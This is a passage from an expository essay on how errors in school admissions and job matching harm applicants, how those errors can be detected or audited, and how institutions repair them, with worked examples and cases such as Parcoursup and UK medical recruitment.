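But when schools rank pupils differently, an applicant can clear the cutoff that the error produced and still fail the test. In the earlier example with North, South and West, suppose North loses student 3's application. North then admits student 2, South admits student 1, and student 3 goes to West. Student 3 has justified envy of student 2, who has lower priority at North, but student 3 also went to West when North had every application. The mistake harmed nobody and gave students 1 and 2 their first choices.

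Several errors at once cause another difficulty. Suppose the clerk records Ben as 50 and Cleo as 40, so that Ana gets A, Dan gets B, Ben gets C and Cleo gets nothing. Correcting only Ben's score would give him B, and correcting only Cleo's would give her B. Each can show that they would have had B but for the error in their own score, but there is only one B. With both scores corrected, Ben gets B and Cleo gets C. The school therefore has to correct every known error before it applies the test to anyone.

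Lotteries need a different version of the test. Suppose 400 pupils with equal priority want 100 seats, the district draws lots, and it leaves one pupil out of the draw by mistake. That pupil has lost a one-in-four chance of admission, though nobody can say whether the pupil would have won a seat.

An error may also reduce an applicant's chance of a place without deciding the outcome. Suppose a weighted lottery allocates a single place, and each applicant's chance is their score divided by the total of all the scores. If the true scores are 90, 80, 70 and 60, Cleo's chance is 70/300, or 23.3 per cent. If the clerk types 50 instead of 70, her chance falls to 50/280, or 17.9 per cent. She loses about 5.5 percentage points, and Ana, Ben and Dan each gain between 1.4 and 2.1. If Dan wins, he doesn't hold Cleo's place as he did when the scores alone decided, because she would probably have lost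 the draw anyway.

The ordinary test may still work where a district records every pupil's lottery number. If the district overlooked a pupil's sibling, it can rerun the match with the same numbers and see whether the pupil gets in. An employer that screens CVs with a language model seldom has a record of the model's random variation that it could reuse in this way. The employer could score an applicant's CV many times and estimate the probability that the CV makes the shortlist, but it would not get a yes or no.

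### An error in Ana's score

Suppose now that a data error cuts Ana's score from 90 to 65, while the other three applicants' files are correct. Ben has the highest recorded score and gets A, Cleo gets B, Ana gets C, and Dan still has no place. The table also shows the opposite mistake, where Ana's score is right but the clerk enters Dan's 60 as 95.

| Applicant | True score | Corrected match | Ana recorded as 65 | Dan recorded as 95 |
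|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | A | C | B |
| Ben | 80 | B | A | C |
| Cleo | 70 | C | B | No place |
| Dan | 60 | No place | No place | A |

The error in Ana's score harms only Ana, who gets her third choice instead of her first. It helps Ben and Cleo, who each move up one place, and makes no difference to Dan. Ana has justified envy of both Ben and Cleo, since she prefers their places and her true score is higher than theirs. Cleo would rather have A than B, but Ben outranks her, so her envy of him is not justified. By the recorded scores, nobody has justified envy, so someone checking only whether the algorithm ran properly would find nothing wrong.

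The size of the error matters as well as its direction. If the clerk had recorded Ana as 85, nothing would have changed, because she would still have been first. At 75 she would have lost A to Ben and taken B, and Cleo would have kept C. At 55 she would have got no place, and Dan would have got C.

An error that raises Dan's score harms three people. Ana loses A to Dan and takes B from Ben, who takes C from Cleo. Cleo loses the most, although the error was not in her file and Dan did not take her place. All three have justified envy of Dan.

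### How an error spreads through a large match

Gale, Marian and Pennock (2024), in *Post-Match Error Mitigation for Deferred Acceptance*, worked out how many people such errors affect when schools have many seats. They were motivated by real cases, including errors in several New York City schools' ranking lists in 2019. They compare each student's school with the one the student would have got without the error, and count students who did worse as harmed and those who did better as helped. The harm or help is direct if the error was in the student's own treatment, and indirect if it came through changes in other students' placements. In the example, the error in Ana's score harms her directly and helps Ben and Cleo indirectly.

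The model covers three kinds of error. In a resource reduction, a school closes after the match and its students lose their seats. In a subtractive error, a school ignores some applicants it should have considered, perhaps because it lost their files. In an additive error, a school ranks some applicants higher than it should, as happened with Dan. The error in Ana's case resembles a subtractive one, except that she was still considered, at a lower score.

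Suppose a school has s seats. In a subtractive error, the school loses each application with probability p. In an additive error, m students apply and the school moves n of those it should have rejected, chosen at random, to the top of its list.

| Error | Directly harmed | Directly helped | With justified envy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource reduction | s | 0 | At most s |
| Subtractive | s × p | 0 | s × p / (1 − p) |
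| Additive | 0 | n | n + (m − s − n) × n / (n + 1) |

If a school with 100 seats loses one application in five, it loses on average 20 files from the top 100 applicants, whom it should have admitted, so it directly harms 20 students. It fills their seats from further down its list, where it loses files at the same rate, so it has to go through about 125 names to find 100 whose files it still has. The 25 applicants it misses (100 × 0.2/0.8) all rank above the last student admitted and have justified envy. Five of them rank below the top 100, so, like student 3, they clear the cutoff that the error produced but fail the but-for test.

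These two numbers depend only on the number of seats and the share of files lost, as long as enough applicants remain to fill the seats. A school with ten thousand applicants would therefore harm no more people than an otherwise identical school with two hundred.

Additive errors leave far more people with justified envy. Suppose 320 students apply for the 100 seats, and the school wrongly moves 10 of the 220 it should have rejected to the top of its list. The 10 students they displace have justified envy, and so does any of the other 210 rejected students who should rank above at least one of the 10 wrongly admitted. The formula gives 10 + 210 × 10/11, or about 201 students.

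Gale and colleagues prove this by summing over every possible rank of the lowest student moved up, but there is a shorter argument. If the 220 are arranged in their true order, the 10 divide the other 210 into 11 groups: those above the first of the 10, those between each consecutive pair, and those below the last. Because the school picked the 10 at random, each group has the same expected size, about 19. Every group except the one below the last of the 10 has justified envy, so the expected share is ten-elevenths. With 4 students moved up, it is four-fifths, however large the school is.

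The result depends heavily on the assumption of random choice. A program that adds a few marks by mistake will mostly lift people who were already close to the cutoff. If the 10 were the best of the rejected students, only the 10 they displaced would have justified envy. The formula fits better when scores have nothing to do with merit, for instance when someone has attached them to the wrong names.

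The table leaves out indirect harm because there is no simple formula for it. One displaced student may displace another, as happened with North, South and West, in a sequence economists call a rejection chain. The chain ends when it reaches a school with a free seat or a student with nowhere left to apply. In the model, students pushed out by an additive error also count as indirectly harmed, even if they are first in the chain, because the error was in somebody else's ranking.

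The length of a chain depends mostly on how much students agree about schools. In the four-applicant example everyone agrees, and one wrong score for Dan moved everybody. Gale and colleagues note that if all participants agree on the ranking of schools and of students, a rejection from the top school starts a chain that runs through the whole market. When students want different schools, a chain soon reaches a school with room. *Signal to noise in matching markets* (2016) proves, in a model with random preferences, that the share of students affected by any one chain shrinks towards zero as the market grows.

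Real preferences lie between these cases, since most families want the popular schools but not in the same order. Gale and colleagues simulated 900 students and ten schools with 100 seats each, where students' and schools' rankings were partly shared and partly individual. When the most popular school wrongly admitted 10 students, it pushed out 10 others, and about 5 more lost out further down the chains. A subtractive error also harmed few people indirectly compared with those it harmed directly. The simulation had 100 spare seats, and chains would probably run longer with none.

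In some cases the groups overlap so little that the number of extra places a school needs depends on the choice of whom to help, and Gale and colleagues compare several ways of choosing. After the additive error, for example, about 15 students did worse than they should have, but about 201 had justified envy.

### Should the last places go by lottery?

If good models pick different people for the last few places, and one model's picks may change from one run to the next, an institution could stop treating the order near the cutoff as exact. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that it should often draw lots.

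Part of their argument comes from the philosopher John Broome, who holds that a person has a claim to a good if fairness requires that they get it. Claims may come from need, merit or desert, and they are comparative. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to either outright ignores the other's claim, while a lottery respects it by giving both a chance. Broome argues that if equal claims deserve equal chances, it would be odd for a slightly weaker claim to deserve none. He therefore proposes a weighted lottery, in which stronger claims get better chances.

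Jain and colleagues add that a model only estimates how strong each person's claim is. A strict ranking treats a predicted difference of one point as a real one, and the same applicants may lose out repeatedly. Employers that buy screening tools from the same vendor may all reject the same person for the same poor reason. If each employer runs its own lottery, they are less likely to all reject the same people.

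The paper proposes raffling only some of the places. In one version, half the places go to the top-ranked applicants, and a group as large as the total number of places draws lots for the rest. With 100 places, ranks 1 to 50 get places, and ranks 51 to 150 draw lots for the other 50. In the paper's simulations, this lowered the expected share of successful selections by less than five percentage points. In one setting with at least three decision-makers, the lottery cut the number of people rejected by every decision-maker by more than 20 per cent, with a loss of 2 per cent.

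They also tried the partial lottery on Swiss records of unemployed people, to pick the quarter most likely to be out of work for at least a year. Picking the top quarter by predicted risk was right about 63 per cent of the time, and the partial lottery lowered this by less than one percentage point. Another version lowered it even less for some kinds of model. The researchers trained 11 models on different samples of the data, gave places to everyone whom all 11 put in the top quarter, and held a weighted draw among the people on whom the models disagreed. A lottery is easiest to defend for this last group, because their selection would otherwise depend on which model the institution happened to train.

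The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can be grossly unfair, because a patient who would lose only a finger might win a medicine over one who would die without it. The partial lottery avoids this by leaving very strong and very weak claims out of the draw. But it gives some people with weak claims no chance, which Broome's argument was meant to rule out. The partial lottery is easier to defend on the grounds of uncertainty, because a model may be unable to separate ranks 90 and 110 but is probably right that the person ranked 5th has a stronger claim than the person ranked 300th.

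Other critics say that nobody can measure claims well enough to set the weights. Jain and colleagues reply that every method of allocation has to measure something. This is a good answer to anyone who prefers a strict ranking, which needs the same measurements and relies on them more heavily, but a weaker one to anyone who would give everyone above a minimum standard an equal chance.

The loss to the institution is harder to dismiss. Jain and colleagues found a small loss in most cases, which means the ranking near the cutoff contained some information, although they suggest the loss may be illusory because the differences being ignored may lie within the model's margin of error. An employer might reasonably accept a loss of one percentage point to spread the chances, while a transplant service might not.

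One could also object that selection is already random enough, because human judges and recruiters often contradict themselves. Jain and colleagues reply that human inconsistency does not distribute chances according to people's claims, and that social biases concentrate the bad outcomes on the same groups. They limit their proposal to comparative decisions. A court should not draw lots for verdicts, because one defendant's guilt does not depend on another's.

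Research funders have tried partial lotteries, often to save reviewers from long arguments over small differences. But *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) cites a finding that a tiny change in one review can switch an existing design from choosing the winners with certainty to drawing them uniformly at random from all applicants. It proposes rules under which a small change in a score can change an applicant's chance of selection only slightly.

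The partial lottery with 100 places has a milder form of this problem, because it replaces one sharp cutoff with two less sharp ones. Under a strict ranking, an error that moves an applicant from rank 100 to 101 takes away their place. If everyone in the draw has the same chance, an error that moves an applicant from rank 50 to 51, or from 150 to 151, lowers their chance of a place by 50 percentage points. Fewer errors would then be decisive, but more applicants would be near a cutoff where an error could lower their chances.

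## Whether an applicant can tell that something went wrong

Applying the but-for test requires every applicant's score and preferences, and a rejected applicant usually has only their own. Cleo is rejected when the clerk enters her 70 as 50. She would have received the same rejection, and it would have been correct, if one more person scoring above 70 had applied for the three places.

Cleo can find this mistake if the school shows her the score it used, because she knows her exam result. A mistake in an applicant's favor is harder to find. When the clerk enters Dan's 60 as 95, the files of the three people harmed contain no errors. Dan is the only applicant who could notice, and he has no reason to complain.

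### Complaints an applicant can prove

*Incontestable Assignments* (Decerf, Haeringer and Van der Linden, 2024) starts from the fact that most school districts allow an appeal only if the student can justify it. The paper assumes that students know who applied, every school's priority order, and how many seats each school has and how many are filled. Students also know their own preferences and result, but nobody else's. A student has a legitimate complaint if their result could not be part of a stable allocation, whatever the other students' preferences were. An allocation is incontestable if no student has a legitimate complaint.

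Decerf and colleagues prove that there are only three grounds for such a complaint. A student can complain that they got a school they would rather not attend at all, that a school they prefer to their own still has an empty seat, or that they were certain of a seat at one of a group of schools but didn't get one.

One can find such a group by taking the student's favourite school or schools and counting the people who have higher priority than the student at one or more of them. If this number, U, is less than the number of seats in the group, Q, the student is certain of a seat there, because those people could not fill the group even if they all wanted to. This need only hold for some of the schools in the group. If U is at least Q for every group checked this way, the student's result usually has an innocent explanation, because people with higher priority might have taken all the seats.

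There are three places, A, B and C, with one seat each, and a single ranking of applicants. Nobody outranks Ana, so she is guaranteed A. One person outranks Ben, so he is guaranteed A or B, and two outrank Cleo, so she is guaranteed A, B or C. Three people outrank Dan, so he can't prove that a rejection was wrong unless a place stays empty. Cleo can prove that her rejection was wrong, as long as she knows that she should be third.

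That condition is hard to meet. If the school builds its published order from the recorded scores, Cleo appears fourth and her rejection looks correct, so she first has to find the error in her score. Decerf and colleagues' test takes the priorities as given and can only reveal mistakes in applying them. Many families also know less than the model assumes, so they can prove less.

### Envy that an applicant cannot show

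Suppose Ana likes C best, while the others still prefer A to B and B to C. With the right scores, Ben gets A, Cleo gets B and Ana gets C. If the clerk enters Ben's 80 as 65, Cleo gets A, Ben gets B and Ana still gets C.

Ben has justified envy of Cleo, because he prefers A and his true score is higher than hers. But he knows only that he got B, that A is full, and that Ana outranks him. If Ana had wanted A, B would have been the right result for him. He could be certain only of getting A or B, and he got B, so he has no legitimate complaint. If he never sees the 65, he loses his first choice because of the error and has no way to show it.

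Every stable allocation is incontestable, but this incontestable allocation is not stable. Decerf and colleagues see an advantage in the weaker standard, because a district that adopts it can give some students a better school without making anyone else worse off. In the example with North, South and West, the district could let students 1 and 2 swap schools, because student 3 could not prove the justified envy that the swap would cause. That may be a good reason to choose one set of rules over another, but it doesn't make incontestability a good test of whether a district has made a mistake, since the allocation is incontestable despite the error in Ben's score.

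Deferred acceptance always produces incontestable allocations. So do top trading cycles, in which students in effect trade their priorities at different schools, and efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, a variant that ignores priorities that keep other students out of a school without helping the students who hold them. Students cannot tell from their own result alone which of the three the district used.

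Under immediate acceptance, a legitimate complaint in Decerf and colleagues' sense is an objection to the rules and not evidence of an error, because it can arise even when the district has followed its rules exactly. For example, Ben's priorities entitle him to A or B, but Cleo can push him down to C by listing B first.

### What applicants can find out together

In the case where Ana wants C, Ben and Cleo could expose the error by sharing their information, because he has 80 and wants A, while she has 70 and got A. Grigoryan and Möller (2023), in *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms*, count how many people would have to do this. A group detects an error if its members' results could not have come from the announced rules, whatever the other applicants reported. The auditability index of a procedure is the smallest number n such that, for every possible error, some group of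 at most n people can detect it.

Grigoryan and Möller (2024), in *Auditability in School Choice*, show that the index is only two for immediate acceptance and for serial dictatorship, in which applicants choose in a fixed order. Under serial dictatorship, everyone ahead of the first person who got the wrong place got the right one, so the place that person should have had was still free at their turn. Someone later in the order now has it, and the two can prove the error together.

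For deferred acceptance, the index is the total number of applicants. The example with North, South and West shows why. Suppose student 3 now lists West first, while student 1 still prefers South and student 2 still prefers North. They all want different schools, so each should get their first choice, but the district mistakenly sends student 1 to North and student 2 to South. Students 1 and 2 can see that they would both like to swap, but this doesn't prove a mistake, because deferred acceptance produced the same result when student 3 listed North first. To prove it, they also need student 3's list. Grigoryan and Möller construct a similar case for any number of applicants, in which a single missing list could have started a rejection chain that explains everyone's result.

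This is a worst case. If only one allocation is stable, two people are enough under deferred acceptance too. Only one is stable when all the schools rank pupils by the same test, which is why Ben and Cleo did not need Ana or Dan.

The choice of procedure can still affect how easily applicants detect or prove an error. *From Immediate Acceptance to Deferred Acceptance* studies 65 English local authorities, 16 of which switched to deferred acceptance after a national ban on immediate acceptance. Deferred acceptance lets families list schools honestly, but may make an error harder to prove. Möller (2026), in *Transparent matching mechanisms*, finds a similar trade-off more generally. He calls a procedure transparent if participants would detect any departure from it. Among strategy-proof procedures that are stable or efficient, only "dictatorial" ones, in which applicants broadly take turns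 to choose, are transparent.

### Errors that benefit someone

In the mistake with North and South, students 1 and 2 both lost their first choice and nobody gained. Errors that are difficult to remedy usually give the place to someone else. Sirguiado and Xie (2026), in *Credibility in School Choice*, consider only departures from the rules that benefit at least one student. They call a procedure credible if every such departure would give at least one student a result that the announced rules could not have produced.

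Deferred acceptance is credible if students know the priorities and can see everyone's assignment. If the published allocation is unstable, some student can see a lower-priority student, or an empty seat, at a school they would prefer. If it is stable, no student does better than under deferred acceptance, which gives all students the best school they could get in any stable allocation. So a district that publishes every placement cannot favour anyone without someone else being able to tell.

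Immediate acceptance is always less credible, whatever students can see, even though two applicants can expose any error in it. A student who sees a lower-priority rival at a preferred school can't tell whether there was an error without the rival's list, since the rival may have ranked that school higher. The two applicants in Grigoryan and Möller share their lists, while the students in Sirguiado and Xie do not.

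As far as Sirguiado and Xie know, most school systems come closer to showing families only their own result than to publishing all the placements. When families see only their own result, top trading cycles and efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance are more credible than deferred acceptance. Publishing all the placements makes deferred acceptance more credible than the other two, but not if students cannot see one another's lottery numbers. In Washington, D.C., school officials approved seven requests in 2015 from politically connected families to bypass the lottery, and a family that had lost the draw could not have seen this in its own result.

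### Scores, ranks and cutoffs

A district can publish more than one student's result but less than everyone's. In *Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions*, Hakimov and Raghavan distinguish two doubts a student may have. The verifiability problem is whether the district computed the match correctly, and the transparency problem is whether it used the promised procedure at all.

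The paper shows that publishing each school's cutoff lets applicants tell that something went wrong. In the case where Ana wants C, the cutoff at A is Cleo's score of 70. Ben scored 80, so he knows at once that something is wrong. Another solution is to have students name one school at a time instead of submitting a full list, so that they learn from their own experience of the process.

Hakimov and Raghavan show that publishing cutoffs and using predictable procedures to collect preferences solve the transparency problem only when combined. Suppose student 1 is mistakenly placed at North and student 2 at South, when each should have had the other's seat. Student 1 has lower priority than student 2 at South, and student 2 has lower priority than student 1 at North, so both would conclude from the cutoffs that their first choice had rightly rejected them. A laboratory experiment in the same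 paper strongly supported the proposed solutions.

Knowing his own rank is of limited use to an applicant. Ben would learn that he was third, but without the others' scores he couldn't tell that the clerk's error had moved him down from second. He also couldn't tell from his rank, even if it were correct, whether the people above him wanted the place. His own recorded score is easier to check, and showing it to him doesn't compromise anyone else's privacy.

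| What the institution discloses | What an applicant can check | What can stay hidden | What others lose in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant's recorded score | Mistakes in their own file | Mistakes in anyone else's | Nothing |
| The applicant's rank | Whether a seat in some group of schools was certain | Whether the rank itself is right | Almost nothing |
| Cutoffs | Whether their true score was high enough | A rival's inflated score | The score of the last person admitted |
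| Every placement and priority | Whether someone with lower priority has a place they wanted | A rival's inflated score | Each person's place and position in the order |

At a school with 100 seats, the cutoff is the score of one pupil whom few people could identify. For a single job, it is the score of the person hired, whom everyone in the office knows. Publishing cutoffs is therefore a more practical remedy for large school systems than for small employers.

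None of the four disclosures would reveal the mistake in Dan's favour. If the clerk has entered his 60 as 95, the cutoff at A is 95, and Ana's 90 is below it. A list of every placement and recorded score would also look correct.

### Outside audits

An auditor can check Dan's original exam paper. Grigoryan and Möller report that the inspector general of Chicago's school board checked more than 18,200 elementary-school admissions from 2016–17, and nearly 6,900 failed. Many principals did not know all the rules, and others knowingly broke them. One had improperly admitted her own four children, a niece and a nephew. Some failures may have been only faulty paperwork, so fewer than 6,900 children may have taken someone else's seat. But a rejected family could hardly have discovered any of this from its rejection letter.

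An audit of a sample is less likely to detect an error. Suppose an auditor sees the reports and results of a random share p of the applicants. Under immediate acceptance, the information from one particular pair is always enough to prove the error, and the chance that the sample includes both applicants is about p². That is 1 per cent if the auditor sees a tenth of the applicants and 25 per cent if the auditor sees half. Under deferred acceptance, the auditor cannot detect the worst-case error without seeing every applicant's report and result.

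These figures are for a single well-hidden error. A fault that affects many people should be easier to catch, because many pairs could prove it. In Gothenburg in 2020, a new computer system miscalculated distances to schools and produced nearly 450 incorrect placements, according to Sirguiado and Xie.

An auditor can look at confidential records without publishing them, but proving the error to a court may require disclosing some of them. Grigoryan and Möller point out that with an index of two, the auditor has to reveal only two people's reports. With deferred acceptance, the auditor may have to reveal everyone's.

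### Who finds the errors

In Boston, a grading error affected more than 100 applicants to selective public schools in 2019 and 2020. Some lost places they should have had, and others got in despite being ineligible. A student's tutor, not the district's own audit, discovered the error. That is one case, but it suggests that families who can pay for expert help are better able to notice a mistake. In 2023, Boston officials sent dozens of students wrong information about their eligibility.

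Not everyone who suspects an error asks for a check. Male university students ask for more regrades than female students, and differences in their courses and other observable characteristics do not explain the gap. In an experiment where participants had only a rough idea of how well they had done, men were willing to pay more for a regrade than women.

Job applicants may not know that software rejected them. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the United Kingdom, examined employers' use of automated recruitment tools and published its findings in 2026. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, most of the employers thought that their tools only supported decisions made by people. These employers required hiring managers to review candidates' scores, usually on a dashboard, and choose whom to take forward. But the ICO found that many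 rejections involved no meaningful human judgement.

In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review all the scores but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. In the same competition, then, a person may carefully consider the successful candidate but not a rejected one.

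Low scores are the least likely to get a second look, including those that are low by mistake. An employer that believes a manager made the decision is unlikely to tell the candidate that they may contest it as an automated decision. The ICO expects employers either to provide the legal safeguards for automated decisions or to give every candidate, including those with low scores, meaningful human consideration.

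## Undoing the allocation

Once an institution has found an error, it can try to put everyone where they should have been, though this means somebody who did nothing wrong loses a place. In a full re-run, it corrects the mistake, runs the whole procedure again and replaces the old result. In a displacement, it only takes one place from its present holder and gives it to the wronged applicant.

When the clerk records Ana's 90 as 65, Ben gets A, Cleo gets B and Ana gets C. Re-running the match with the right score moves Ana up to A, Ben down to B and Cleo down to C. Ben and Cleo end up where they would have been without the error, so they can't object to the new result itself, only to the school having promised them something better.

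Displacement seems gentler because it moves only two people, but it leaves Ben with justified envy of Cleo, which he didn't have before. Ana takes A, Ben's first choice, from him. Ben takes C, which Ana has left, and Cleo keeps B. Ben prefers B to C and has 80 to Cleo's 70. The school was right to take A from him, but it has put him in his third choice when his score entitles him to his second.

If Ben now uses Ana's argument against Cleo, the school can hardly refuse him. He takes B, and Cleo takes C, which is empty again. Handling the complaints one at a time has produced the same result as the re-run. In this example, displacement differs from a re-run only if the school hears no complaints after the first.

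### Claims that undo themselves

A chain of claims like this doesn't always help the student who starts it. In *Essentially Stable Matchings*, Troyan, Delacrétaz and Kloosterman (2020) trace what happens when a district grants one student's claim and then the claims of everyone displaced as a result. The first student claims a seat at a school she prefers, where she has higher priority than someone already admitted. The school admits her and rejects its lowest-priority student, who then claims a seat at the school they like best among those where they have the same kind of claim, and so on. The chain ends when someone takes an empty seat, when a displaced student has no school left to claim, or when the first student loses the seat she claimed, in which case Troyan et al. call her claim vacuous.

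Ana's claim to A is not vacuous, since she still has A when Cleo takes the empty seat at C. Student 3's claim to North is vacuous. When North lost student 3's application, student 2 got North, student 1 got South and student 3 got West. Suppose North finds the application and gives student 3 the seat. Student 2 then takes student 1's seat at South, where student 2 has higher priority. Student 1 has higher priority than student 3 at North, and takes the North seat from student 3. Student 3 returns to West, and students 1 and 2 each end up with their second choice instead of their first.

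The but-for test gave the same answer, but the chain also shows the harm that granting the claim would do. An allocation is essentially stable if every claim anyone could make in it is vacuous. Troyan and colleagues prove that carrying out a claim in such an allocation leaves every student whose place changes worse off.

The chain stops when a student loses the seat she claimed, even though she may have a good claim to another school. Troyan and colleagues found that letting her continue doesn't change which allocations are essentially stable. A tougher objection is that the district could refuse to hear student 2, which would let student 3 keep North. But student 2's claim to South rests on the same rule as student 3's claim to North, and it's hard to see why the district should apply the rule once and then stop.

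The result does not help an institution that ranks everyone on a single scale. Each person in the chain then ranks below the person who displaced them, so nobody further down can take the seat back from the student who made the first claim. A company filling one job, or a group of schools using the same test, therefore can't answer a justified complaint by saying that the remedy would undo itself. A district whose schools rank pupils differently should follow the chain to the end before granting anything. It has the lists and priorities to do this, although the complaining student usually doesn't.

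### Restoring stability with the fewest changes

A district might accept some disruption but want as little as possible. Computer scientists have studied how to update a stable allocation after preferences or priorities change. *Deepening the (Parameterized) Complexity Analysis of Incremental Stable Matching Problems* (2022) looks for the new stable allocation that is closest to the old one. *Theory of and Experiments on Minimally Invasive Stability Preservation in Changing Two-Sided Matching Markets* (2021) measures closeness by counting the pairs of applicant and place that appear in only one of the two allocations. Moving one person from B to C counts as two changes, because one pair disappears and another appears.

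In Ana's case, the old allocation was stable under the recorded scores, but the corrected match is the only stable allocation under the true ones. Reaching it requires moving all three people, which counts as six changes, and no algorithm can do it with fewer. The 2021 paper also covers a looser standard that allows a limited number of blocking pairs, each made up of an applicant and a place to which the applicant has a justified claim. Keeping the old allocation takes no changes and leaves two blocking pairs, Ana with A and Ana with B. Swapping Ana and Ben takes four changes and leaves one, Ben with B.

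When several allocations are stable, the one closest to the mistaken allocation may not be the corrected match. In the earlier case, student 3 lists West first, and the district mistakenly sends student 1 to North and student 2 to South, although both should have had their first choice. The mistaken allocation is also stable, since student 1 has top priority at North and student 2 at South. An algorithm that restores stability with the fewest changes would therefore change nothing, and both students would stay in their second choice.

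Minimising changes to an allocation makes sense when circumstances have changed and nobody is to blame, for example because a family has moved away. After an error, however, it gives the people who gained from the mistake the same protection as everyone else, and may leave a wronged applicant with nothing.

### What a repair should protect

Gale and colleagues object to simply running the match again, because people make plans once they have an offer. They think it would be wrong, for example, to evict a family that has moved into a public housing flat that should have gone to someone else. They propose four goals for repairing a match instead. The repair should not harm anyone the error did not directly harm, and it should not withdraw offers. If it needs new places, it should add as few as possible and distribute them fairly. Whoever made the mistake should bear the burden.

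No method meets all four goals in every case. Re-runs and displacement add no places but withdraw offers. If the institution keeps every offer and has no empty places, it can move a wronged applicant up only by adding a place, so all of Gale and colleagues' strategies let schools add places. Gale and colleagues also assume that each student gets a single new offer and can refuse it, because the student may have signed a lease or come to like their assigned school.

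If a school's error directly kept students out, the "direct only" strategy offers them a seat there. New York did this after the errors in its 2019 match. "Stability restoration" has the school admit everyone who wants to come and ranks above its lowest-ranked admitted student. "Best-of-both" offers every student the better of their current place and the one they would have had in the corrected match.

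The strategies differ most when an error has raised someone's rank. If the clerk records Dan's 60 as 95, the possible repairs have the following results.

| Repair | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan | Seats at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | B | C | No place | A | 1 |
| Full re-run | A | B | C | No place | 1 |
| Swap Ana and Dan | A | C | No place | B | 1 |
| Direct only | A | C | No place | A | 2 |
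| Best-of-both | A | B | C | A | 2 |
| Stability restoration | A | A | A | A | 4 |

The "direct only" remedy helps Ana, the first person Dan pushed out, but not Ben and Cleo, although the same mistake moved them down. Gale and colleagues see no good reason to favour Ana in cases like this one, where the error was in somebody else's score. Stability restoration puts all four applicants in A and leaves B and C empty. Best-of-both gives everyone a place at least as good as their corrected one, and it needs one extra seat because Ana's move frees B for Ben and his move frees C for Cleo. If Ana has already found a flat near B and refuses to move, the extra seat has to be at B, even if A's office made the mistake.

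Best-of-both still leaves people with justified envy, since Ben and Cleo would both prefer A and outrank Dan. But Gale and colleagues prove that it never creates new justified envy. Suppose the repair moves Ana to her corrected place, and Ben would prefer that place to his own. Ben's place is at least as good for him as his corrected one, so he must also prefer Ana's place to his corrected one. Because the corrected match is stable, Ana must have higher priority at her place than Ben.

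Stability restoration addresses justified envy, while best-of-both addresses actual harm. Which matters more depends partly on what the institution is trying to repair. The applicants most likely to complain are those who know a friend with a lower score who got in, which is how the New York error came to light. An applicant further down a rejection chain may have lost more and never find out.

For lost applications, the difference in the number of added seats is small. If a school with 100 seats loses one application in five, the direct-only remedy adds 20 seats on average and stability restoration adds 25. Gale and colleagues think the extra five may be worth it. If the school loses half its applications, direct-only adds 50 seats and stability restoration adds 100. In their simulations of this case, the school that grew most under best-of-both gained 48 seats on average, almost exactly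 the number of students who moved.

Stability restoration is impractical when ranks were wrongly raised. A school that has wrongly admitted 10 of 320 applicants would have to take about 200 more, leaving it with three times as many pupils as seats. Best-of-both would move about 15 students. Gale and colleagues also suggest "near-stable expansion", which ignores the wrongly admitted students when testing for envy, so that the weakest of them doesn't set the school's new admission standard. It can also spread the extra seats over several schools, though some of the burden then falls on schools that did nothing wrong.

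They tested a similar method, "stable expansion", for a school that closes after the match. Each displaced student gets their favourite school among those where they rank above every rejected applicant, even if that school is full. Nobody else moves, and the result is stable. When the most popular of the ten schools in the simulation closed, its 100 students needed about 86 extra seats, and most of them got their second choice. The school that grew most gained 26 seats on average and 42 in the worst of 100 runs. A system without the simulation's spare seats would need more extra seats.

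### Results that institutions took back

Institutions have withdrawn published offers by the thousand, although Gale and colleagues treat such offers as hard to withdraw. On 16 May 2019, a day after France's university admissions platform, Parcoursup, opened its offer period, candidates had received more than 50,000 offers that programmes could not be sure of honouring. In its *Rapport au parlement* (2020), the platform's ethics committee (Comité éthique et scientifique de Parcoursup) traced the error to 400 programmes. A programme could make offers to as many candidates as it had seats, or to everyone down to a chosen rank in the expectation that some would refuse. Some managers had confused the two settings and had sent in their data too late for the usual checks. A question by the MP Carvounas, *Dysfonctionnements rencontrés par la plateforme ParcourSup*, put the number of people affected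 at nearly 70,000.

The ministry reset the candidates' files the next morning. It returned those who had ranked too low for a real place to the waiting list, and reopened other offers that candidates had turned down after getting the mistaken one. If those offers had stayed closed, a candidate who had refused a place in law because a medical school had accepted them could have ended up with neither. Replying to *Dysfonctionnement de la plateforme Parcoursup*, a question from another MP, Le Fur, the ministry said it had restored each candidate's situation to what it should have been.

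According to the Comité éthique et scientifique de Parcoursup, the incident had no lasting consequences, because by 30 May every affected candidate had an offer that met their wishes. This may mean only that each had an offer from some programme they had applied to, not necessarily the one that withdrew its offer. The timing also helped, because the ministry corrected the error on the third day of a two-month process in which Parcoursup keeps making offers as candidates accept and refuse.

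On 3 May 2018 the Royal College of Physicians discovered a human error in the final scores of doctors applying for UK specialist training posts, according to its *Apology for an error affecting ST3 medical specialty recruitment* (2018). It recalled every offer in the medical specialties (Royal College of Physicians of Edinburgh, 2018). Agency reports in Millennium Post's *1,500 junior doctors' job offers in UK withdrawn after blunder* (2018) put the number of withdrawn offers at up to 1,500 and blamed a transfer of data from one computer program to another. National Health Executive's *Junior doctor jobs offers withdrawn after admin blunder* mentions deposits on new homes.

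The college argued that a re-run was the only way to be fair to all the candidates. Displacing holders one at a time would have been difficult, because so many scores were wrong and each correction could have changed the answer to the next complaint. The re-run used the preferences on record on 4 May, and new offers were due to start on 10 May. According to National Health Executive's *Junior doctor job offers reissued following admin error* (2018), by the end of the month all the doctors who had lost offers had posts, and 39 trainees who had got nothing the first time had offers too. These 39 benefited most clearly, but the re-run will also have given some doctors posts they preferred to the ones they had lost, and others posts they liked less.

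The American diversity visa lottery was harder to repair. The State Department picks 100,000 people at random each year, who can then apply for 50,000 visas. In 2011 it used a new program that was supposed to shuffle the numbered entries before picking the winners, but it picked them in roughly the order they had arrived. As a result, 98 per cent of the winners had applied on the first two days of a thirty-day period. The department had never drawn a valid random order, so it could not work out who should have won and could only draw again.

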